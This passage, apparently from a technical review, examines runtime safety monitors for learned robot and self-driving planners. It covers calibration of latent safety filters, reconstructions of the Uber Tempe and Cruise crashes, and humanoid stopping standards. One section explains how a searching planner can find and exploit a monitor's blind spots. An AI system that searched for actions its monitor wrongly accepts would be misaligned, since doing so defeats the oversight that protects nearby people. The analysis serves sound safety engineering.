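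Calibration didn't reveal the problem, because both filters missed about 2% of all hazards, in line with their 2% target. But the filter with the shared latent state missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 2.9% for the filter with the separate encoder. It also rejected so many safe actions that the planner reached only 39% of its goals, compared with 72% with the separate encoder. However, 6% of runs with the separate encoder ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% with the shared latent state. These results come from one simulated task.

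A separate encoder can't recover information that the sensor didn't record. In the rice experiment, the policy and the camera-only monitor both relied on images that don't show whether the bottle is full. Before calibration, that monitor estimated less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the actions that caused one. With the touch sensor, this happened in only one of 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues found that missing information can also make the fallback fail. In another task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. With only an ordinary camera, the filter's fallback left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. When the filter also had an infrared camera, the fallback lifted the pan every time. A third version learned to predict infrared images during training but used only the ordinary camera when deployed. It also lifted the pan every time,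 though at less consistent temperatures.

Gaps in the training data cause a similar problem. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a world model trained without recordings of a car entering a certain danger zone. When the model predicted a run into that zone, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. To address this, they train several prediction networks and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the policy failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with an ordinary image-based filter and 20% with a filter that also counted disagreement. Unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration, which guarantees a limit on false alarms in familiar situations but not on how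 many unfamiliar situations the filter misses.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of their policy and used disagreement between them as a warning. This warning scored 0.525 at separating safe from unsafe states, where guessing scores 0.5. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, disagreement stayed low even though the predictions were wrong.

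### When a planner finds the monitor's mistakes

A calibrated monitor misses a known share of unsafe actions, but a planner that searches may send it an atypical selection. If a monitor misses 2% of unsafe actions independently and a planner tries 100 different ones, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through. This can happen without the planner being designed to deceive the monitor, if it scores an unsafe shortcut above safe alternatives and keeps searching for a version that the monitor accepts. If the planner and monitor use the same world model, a single attempt may be enough because, as the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable.

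No published test appears to have measured how often this happens with a runtime safety monitor. The closest evidence concerns planners that exploit errors in predictions of task success. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined planners that search a world model for actions whose predicted outcome looks most like a picture of the goal. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that a plan found earlier in the search had solved. Further searching had found plans whose predicted outcomes looked more like the goal but which worked worse.

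Other evidence suggests that the type of search may matter less than expected. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners' predicted and actual rewards. All of them overestimated their reward by nearly the same amount, and there was no evidence that the paper's gradient-based planner exploited the model more than random sampling did.

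TAIL-Safe's correction step is also a search for actions with a higher monitor score, so it could choose an action that the monitor scores too highly. The score peaks at demonstrated actions and the search stops after ten small steps, which should limit this problem, but Ahmed and Begum didn't test for it separately.

Calibrating on typical actions can't rule out this kind of exploitation. The maze study calibrated its filters on random actions and left planner-proposed ones for future work. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, because a new policy takes the robot to different states. The paper adds a correction for the size of that change. Without this correction, engineers would need to collect new calibration data with the planner and monitor running together,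 and again whenever either changed.

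## Two self-driving car crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Like the robots in the earlier sections, self-driving cars have a planner, automatic responses that can override it, and sometimes a person as the last fallback. Investigators have reconstructed two US crashes in enough detail to show what each part did. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

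### Tempe: an object that kept changing class

Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving an 11-mile test loop. It carried a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recordings to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

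The car's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to keep following the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no goal, but the software could still predict a crossing if it tracked the person consistently. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path.

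Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
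| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's way. Her successive positions would have shown steady sideways movement towards the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her to the right, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. The car was already slowing slightly, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

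### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression." During the delay, the software could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

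If the car could then still avoid the collision within the same two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It never braked hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

These rules therefore defined an emergency as a hazard that needed more braking than the software would apply. If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the car was closer and needed to brake even harder. The car could brake hard in an emergency only if the situation had eased during the delay.

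In Tempe, the delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and then the alert sounded. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Like nuisance triggers on aircraft, these false alarms can be dangerous, because a car that brakes unexpectedly may be hit from behind. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for a separate 2024 recall gives this risk as the reason for the recall. Other drivers ran into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, though some of these may not have followed unnecessary braking.

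The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s.

| Response at 1.2 seconds | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Full braking on that road (about 9 m/s²), reached instantly | Stops after 21 m, just before the point of impact |
| Uber's maximum of 7 m/s², reached instantly | Reaches the point of impact at just under 20 mph |
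| Uber's maximum, building up at Uber's permitted rate | Reaches the point of impact at 30 to 35 mph |
| What the car did | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Removing the delay alone would have slowed the car only modestly, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up would still have applied. The car would also have arrived slightly later, giving Herzberg a little more time to get clear. The late recognition and the braking limits together did more than the delay to keep the car from stopping in time.

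The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. But it criticized Uber for combining the delay with a rule that the car should not brake to soften a crash it could not avoid, which left fewer layers of protection.

### Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came with a separate collision-avoidance system, City Safety, that warns the driver and then brakes automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It worked normally when a person drove the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

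Volvo and Uber gave two reasons why Uber ran its system alone. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. Volvo also hadn't designed the brake module to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent one.

The NTSB report includes Volvo's simulation of what City Safety would have done. Volvo ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on the video of the crash. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

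The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, City Safety's stated limit for avoiding pedestrian collisions or reducing their severity. Thatcham Research, a British organization that tests car safety, provided better evidence with a track test. It drove the same model at the crash speed towards a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

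In Volvo's simulation, City Safety began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency, so most of City Safety's advantage came from braking immediately and hard rather than from recognizing the emergency much sooner.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

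The board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. The board attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

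The operator was Uber's main protection in an emergency, so each safety layer the company removed made her attention more important. Research on automation suggests that relying on her attention was risky. The NTSB notes that people become worse at detecting a system's failures as those failures become rarer.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators per car and a camera system that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked to reduce the severity of unavoidable crashes. Uber also phased out the one-second delay. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started controlled braking more than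 four seconds before the original impact. If so, the improved predictions would have made an emergency response unnecessary.

### San Francisco: the first impact

The Cruise car had no operator on board. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned with General Motors, made up of a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the evening of 2 October 2023, the car crossed Market Street on a green light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. A pedestrian crossing ahead against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan.

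| Seconds from the Cruise car's contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
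| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting her, about when she landed in its lane. A typical human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

The software's earlier predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not where a collision might throw someone. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor. Between the Nissan's impact and the start of braking, the Cruise car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph.

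### A frontal collision recorded as a side collision

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between several responses, such as making an emergency stop and staying in place, or pulling over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car had hit, how severe the impact seemed and which part of the car had made contact.

The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was lying low in front of the car, mostly hidden from its lidars. Just before impact, the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, which called for a less severe response. Exponent identifies this error as the root cause of the car's second movement.

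Even then, the car shouldn't have moved. It was already in the outermost lane, which met the requirement for pulling over, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore rejected the location, and the car drove off to find another, reaching 7.7 mph while dragging the woman.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never tracked them. Her body's resistance to the car's motion caused a traction-control event 3.8 seconds after contact, but the car kept going. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel's rotation had diverged enough from the other wheels' to trigger a vehicle-fault check, which stopped the car even though it had not detected a person underneath.

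The software's classification of the pedestrian kept changing as she tumbled, but unlike in Tempe, this made no difference to what the car did after impact, because its post-collision rules treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. The software's error was misjudging her position. Exponent adds that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

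### The recall and the limits of the investigation

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped operating its driverless cars elsewhere too. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the recall of the collision-detection software in 950 cars. Cruise had updated the software, and the report states that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the update. It doesn't explain how the new version recognizes such cases.

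Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing was unlikely to reveal it, because Cruise had driven only about five million miles in total. By the $3/n$ rule from the first section, a company would need about 30 million miles without such a collision to be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. Cruise could have found the problem more easily by asking in advance when pulling over could hurt somebody.

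Exponent's investigation was less independent than the NTSB's. It relied on data and interviews provided by Cruise, which removed much of the technical detail from the public version. Exponent also did not assess Cruise's safety culture or its safety systems as a whole, so its report has no counterpart to the NTSB's findings about Uber's management. Quinn Emanuel mainly examined what Cruise told the authorities. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings with regulators on 3 October, but the presenters played a video instead of pointing out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) observes that the report includes long quotations from Cruise's internal discussions but nothing about General Motors' own.

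### Two ways for a safety response to fail

Investigators established what the software did in each crash and which rules it followed. Describing both crashes as failures of arbitration between a planner and a safety response is an interpretation.

In the Tempe case, Uber's designers had decided in advance to hold back the safety response if there was a disagreement. They delayed their own emergency braking by one second and switched Volvo's off. Each decision had a technical reason, but together they left the safety driver as the only protection that could act immediately, and nobody was checking that she was watching the road.

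In San Francisco, the software detected a collision, selected a safety response and carried it out as designed, with nothing holding it back. The response caused harm because it was based on a wrong position for the pedestrian and a wrong map.

A remedy for one crash might therefore not help in the other. Quicker and stronger emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but giving Cruise's post-collision response more authority would not have helped the woman under the car. The Simplex architecture from the F-16 section requires a backup to be safe in every state from which it takes over. Pulling over is not safe with somebody under the car, and the software had ruled out that anybody was there using the same object tracking that had lost her.

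Staying stopped would have been much better in this case, but it isn't safe everywhere. Cruise designed the pull-over because a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard. A better rule might require that, after hitting something, the car have positive evidence that the space under and around it is clear before it moves again. A tracking error would then more often leave the car stationary than set it moving.

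### How current systems check a learned planner

As developers let learned models do more of the driving, it becomes more important to check what those models propose. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) outlines the approach of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a third network that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard validation layer then checks those trajectories.

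Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that layer in more detail. The layer checks every trajectory the planner proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. In this arrangement, the planner can't override the check. What the car does after a rejection can matter a lot, as Cruise's crash shows, but the post doesn't describe it. The car might take the planner's next-best trajectory, for example, or switch to a prepared stop.

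Waymo describes the validation layer, too, as AI-based and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. The checks against fixed limits may be simple, but learned components can still contribute to the layer's decision and to the description of the scene that the decision relies on.

Waymo calls the layer independent, but it is unclear how independent it is. According to the 2025 post, the network that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Sharing this information saves computing time and gives the checker a detailed description of the scene. It could also cause the network and the checker to miss the same things, as happened in the maze experiment in the previous section.

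A checker that used the same tracked objects and map as Cruise's driving software would probably have approved the pull-over, since the car was moving slowly and the software was tracking nobody in its way. Catching the error would have required different evidence, such as the side camera's view of the pedestrian's legs or the force resisting the wheels. Waymo's posts don't establish whether its validation layer has such evidence of its own.

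Some developers rely more heavily on a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that such end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety standard on their own at the scale it operates. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of these systems, and points out that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Thirumalai's claim reflects Waymo's experience with these systems, but the company has not published a comparison that would let outsiders test the claim.

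An end-to-end planner can still have a separate checker. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software, supplied for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, pairs an end-to-end system for ordinary driving with a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the full driving system. Its name suggests that it helps choose between the learned planner and the conventional one.

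A parallel system of this kind comes closer to what Uber and Volvo lacked in 2018, a way to keep two systems active and choose between their commands. Its designers still have to decide which command takes priority, how quickly, and what evidence is enough to dismiss an alarm as false, questions that Uber answered by disabling one of the two systems.

### How often the planner and checker disagree

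Neither of Waymo's posts gives the number of trajectories its validation layer rejects, or the share of those rejections that are false alarms. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) does report crash statistics. Over more than 220 million driverless miles, it reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer with any reported injury, than human drivers had in the same areas.

These are strong results for the whole system, but they don't show how much the checker contributes. Suppose one car's planner proposes a dangerous trajectory every 10,000 miles and its checker misses one in 1,000 of them. Another car's planner proposes one every million miles, but its checker misses one in ten. In both cars, a dangerous trajectory gets through every 10 million miles. If new software made both planners propose dangerous trajectories ten times as often, one would get through every million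 miles in both cars. If instead new conditions, such as snow, made each checker miss half of the dangerous trajectories, one would get through every 20,000 miles in the first car and every two million in the second.

A rejection rate would also be hard to interpret on its own. A high rate could mean the planner is poor or the checker is too cautious, and a low rate could mean both are missing the same hazards. To tell these apart, a developer would need to review samples of rejected trajectories for false alarms and approved ones for missed hazards, and record what the car did after each rejection. In Tempe, it would have been useful to record each time the software suppressed its own braking and whether the hazard was real.

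## Safety standards for legged robots, which can fall when switched off

A humanoid robot needs its motors to stand, unlike a self-driving car, which stays upright when it stops and switches off. Cutting a humanoid's power, the usual last resort with a dangerous machine, therefore makes it fall over, possibly onto someone. Most safety standards for machinery assume that a machine without power is harmless.

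### A circuit that cuts the power

Factories usually protect people with a safety circuit separate from the machine's main controller. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, divides such a circuit into detection, evaluation and reaction. A light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) or an emergency-stop button detects the problem. A small dedicated computer evaluates the signal, and a pair of heavy switches called contactors disconnects the motors. As in the Simplex architecture, engineers don't have to verify the program that controls the machine.

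ISO 13849-1 rates the reliability of each safety function by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level depends mainly on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves people unprotected. Level d requires a probability below one in a million, and level e below one in ten million. Engineers also have to consider how much of the circuit is duplicated, what share of its faults it can detect, and whether one cause could disable both copies. In a Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, the three parts together have a probability of $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, which is well within level e and equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of operation. On a parallel scale of safety integrity levels (SIL), SIL 2 roughly matches level d and SIL 3 matches level e.

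Stop categories, from the standard IEC 60204-1, describe how the machine stops:

- Category 0: the circuit cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1: the motors bring the machine to rest under power, and then the circuit cuts the power.
- Category 2: the motors bring the machine to rest and stay powered.

### Why a walking robot can't just switch off

A biped's legs buckle without power, and brakes that lock the joints would only partly help. With locked joints, the robot stays up if its centre of mass is above its feet, but in the middle of a step it often isn't. The robot then tips over like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height $h$ and a horizontal distance $x$ beyond the edge of its foot, then for small angles

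$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{h}\,x$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $h = 0.9$ m, a motionless robot that is 5 cm out of balance is more than 13 cm out half a second later.

By the same equation, a robot walking at speed $v$ comes to rest above its foot if it places that foot $v\sqrt{h/g}$ ahead of its centre of mass. This position is called the capture point, and Amazon's researchers used it for their load-carrying G1. It is 30 cm ahead at 1 m/s and 15 cm at 0.5 m/s. If the stop command arrives while a leg is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues add that stopping too abruptly can cause a fall.

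Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a related problem with an early version of its humanoid robot, Digit. The safety controller was outside the robot, and Digit fell when it had trouble communicating with the controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists the controller's safety functions as meeting performance level d. Agility still considered these measures insufficient to protect people nearby and kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

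Ding and colleagues measured the limits of the conventional approach. They built a safety circuit from certified parts around a Unitree G1 that moved small cubes in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. If someone interrupts the light curtain on the open side, the safety computer sends the robot a radio message, and the robot's own walking policy brings it to a balanced standstill.

| Step | Time (milliseconds) |
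|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety computer decides | 15–40 |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 typically, 192 at most |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to rest | 300–1,000 |

The paper gives a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, but that assumes a typical radio delay. With the longest delay the system allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. Another standard, ISO 13855, uses this time to calculate how far the light curtain must be from the hazard. At the standard's assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the curtain must be at least 1.8 to 2.0 m away, which is more than the width of the cell. If the robot is walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, the required distance could increase by about half a metre.

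The last two steps cause most of the delay, and nobody can yet certify them because the G1's computer isn't safety-rated hardware and nobody has established how often its balancing policy fails. The robot needs continuous power and computation to stay standing, whereas contactors stay open without either.

In 12 trials, the researchers cut off communication in four different ways, and the robot came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. The researchers tentatively compare this stop to Category 1 but leave the classification open. It seems closer to Category 2 because the robot has to stay powered to remain standing, unless it later settles into a position where it can switch off.

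### The rules in December 2026

No published international standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance. The table compares the main rules that apply or will soon apply.

| Rule | Status | Binding? | Learned control | Independent monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025 revision) | Published | Voluntary | Not mentioned in its scope | Includes safety-rated monitoring for work near people |
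| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Voluntary once published | Not mentioned in its scope | Not mentioned in its scope |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from early 2027 | Yes | Covers some learned safety components | Calls for remote supervision by a person, where relevant |
| China's first six humanoid standards | In force from 1 April 2027 | Recommended only | Sets performance targets for any technical approach | None among the requirements a drafter describes |

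ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, applies only in industrial settings and excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025). For robots working near people, it allows safety methods such as slowing down, keeping a distance, stopping and limiting force. Ding and colleagues point out that these methods assume a stopped robot is safe. Melonee Wise, then an Agility executive, also objected in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that wheeled mobile robots stay safe mainly by not touching anything, while humanoids are useful because they touch things.

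A new standard is needed because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, according to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO listed it as a working draft in June 2025 and now lists it as a committee draft under consultation. It still needs a wider vote and final approval before publication. It covers only workplaces closed to the public, and a planned second part will deal with installing the robots for particular jobs. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

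The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, legally binds companies that sell machines in the EU. As adopted in 2023, it requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This applies to a learned component that performs a safety function, such as detecting people, but not to a learned planner with a separate, conventional safety circuit. The wording leaves unclear whether the requirement covers a network that no longer changes after training. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation calls for a function that lets a person supervise and stop the machine remotely, which is different from an automatic monitor that checks each action.

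China's market regulator approved the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots in October, according to 新浪科技's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), on the news site Sina. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers simulation tests. All six are recommended rather than mandatory, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), from a Chinese trade site. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), in the newspaper 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), interviews E Lei, whose organization led the drafting of the motion-control standard. The article calls a speed of 0.5 m/s near people a safety "red line", but also describes it as a suggested maximum.

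Most of the other figures in the interview concern the robot's abilities. It must update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second, walk stably at 1 m/s or more on flat ground, and succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. E describes these targets as minimums. Buyers can use them to compare robots, but a robot could meet them all and still have no certified way to stop.

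China may introduce binding rules. On 2 December, its industry ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, according to 周 and 张's Xinhua news agency report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). One standard would cover ethical design, and eight others would cover topics including electrical and mechanical safety. These are plans to write standards, so they impose no requirements yet. An earlier draft plan, described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), sets a target of at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028.

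### Halos: a safety processor beside the neural networks

In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, hardware and software that run safety checks on the same chip as a robot's neural networks. The checks run on a "safety island", a group of processors with its own memory. According to an NVIDIA product brief, the island also has its own power supply line and clocks, so a fault elsewhere on the chip is less likely to affect it.

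The design that NVIDIA describes in most detail uses cameras mounted around a workplace. Neural networks detect and track people and vehicles. A separate program checks whether the images are reliable, for example whether something is blocking a camera or the lighting differs from that in the training data. Another program combines the reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive late. Finally, fixed rules on the safety island determine whether to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily mute its onboard safety sensors.

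NVIDIA's example of muting is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's sensors can wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles and make it move very slowly. If the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the island mutes those sensors. It reactivates them when a worker enters or when the image check reports a problem.

As with RoboGuard, the rules protect only people the system has detected. If the networks miss a worker in a clear, ordinary-looking image, the image check raises no alarm, and the island mutes the sensors that might have detected the worker.

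Parts of Halos are available, but the complete system for a humanoid has only been announced. The product brief describes the chip's protection against random hardware faults as "compatible up to" SIL 2, and SIL 3 for the safety island. Those ratings apply to the hardware, not to a whole robot. In June, the inspection company TÜV Rheinland was still examining whether the platform was ready for certification, according to NVIDIA. It had already inspected the forklift system, but only as a safety concept. As of November, NVIDIA's product page, *Robotics Safety*, still offered the core software as early access.

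Agility plans to use NVIDIA's Halos platform on board its fifth-generation Digit to detect people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company presented its new humanoid in September. NVIDIA's inspection lab is to check the safety software before an outside agency decides on final certification. Halos thus helps a humanoid's maker with detection and evaluation. NVIDIA's documents also describe how Halos sends a stop signal, but not how a biped can respond without falling, so the maker must still solve the hardest part of the reaction.

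### Crouching, sitting or moving away

Besides standing still, a humanoid could respond to danger by crouching, which reduces the height of a possible fall. It could also sit or kneel in a position that needs no power, and the safety circuit could then switch it off, as in a true Category 1 stop. If the robot is blocking an exit or leaning over somebody, moving away may be better than lowering itself.

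None of these actions is safe from every state. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.5 m reduces the energy of a fall by 44%, but the robot also tips over about a third faster, according to the pendulum equation. Sitting requires clear space behind the robot. Moving away requires a clear path and working sensors, and it keeps the robot in motion for longer.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* defines what engineers need to know about a fallback. For a robot in state $x$, it is the probability

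$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr\big(\text{safe final posture within } T_{\max},\ \text{no failure on the way} \mid x\big)$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the time allowed, and a failure can be a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. The paper's fallback brings a G1 to a standing position with both feet on the ground and both arms raised. The researchers took states from recordings of the robot at work, simulated the fallback from each one, and trained a network to predict whether it would succeed. Failures were rare, so they ran more simulations in the regions where the network's predictions were worst. At runtime, the monitor triggers the fallback when the predicted probability drops below a chosen threshold.

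The probability of a fall depends on the fallback, such as standing or sitting, as well as the robot's state, so evidence for one fallback doesn't apply to another. A robot holding a heavy box in front of it might be able to take a step and stand, but topple forwards if it crouched. A robot with several fallbacks also needs a reliable way to choose between them. If standing fails in 1% of states and sitting fails in a different 1%, always choosing correctly would avoid every failure, while always choosing wrongly would lead to failure in 2% of states. Switching fallbacks partway through creates further cases to check.

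Interrupting a task can be dangerous even if the robot keeps its balance, such as when it has half lowered a load onto a shelf. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends testing this by withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its response with an approved plan. Random tests are good at finding common problems but are less likely to hit the brief moment in a step when a stop would fail, so they can't replace a targeted search like the one in the stoppability study.

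### Can a learned component be a safety function?

Supporters of learned safety functions argue that robots can't work outside cages without them. A light curtain needs a fixed boundary and can't distinguish a person from a box, whereas a network can find people in an open warehouse. As evidence for such a network, Agility proposes that engineers measure how well it works, what makes it fail and whether the system detects those failures before deploying it. They would then monitor it in use for declining performance and conditions they hadn't anticipated. Standards bodies are preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions.

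Ding and colleagues accept that a stoppability monitor could reduce the risk, but not that its predictions amount to a certifiable failure rate. Engineers can calculate a contactor's failure rate from how many times it can switch before it wears out, but they have no such figure for a network. Three of the four researchers also co-wrote the stoppability study, which presents its method as a way to support certification. The two views are compatible if engineers treat the monitor as extra protection and don't count it towards the performance level. Ding and colleagues treat their own robot's lidar-based obstacle stop this way.

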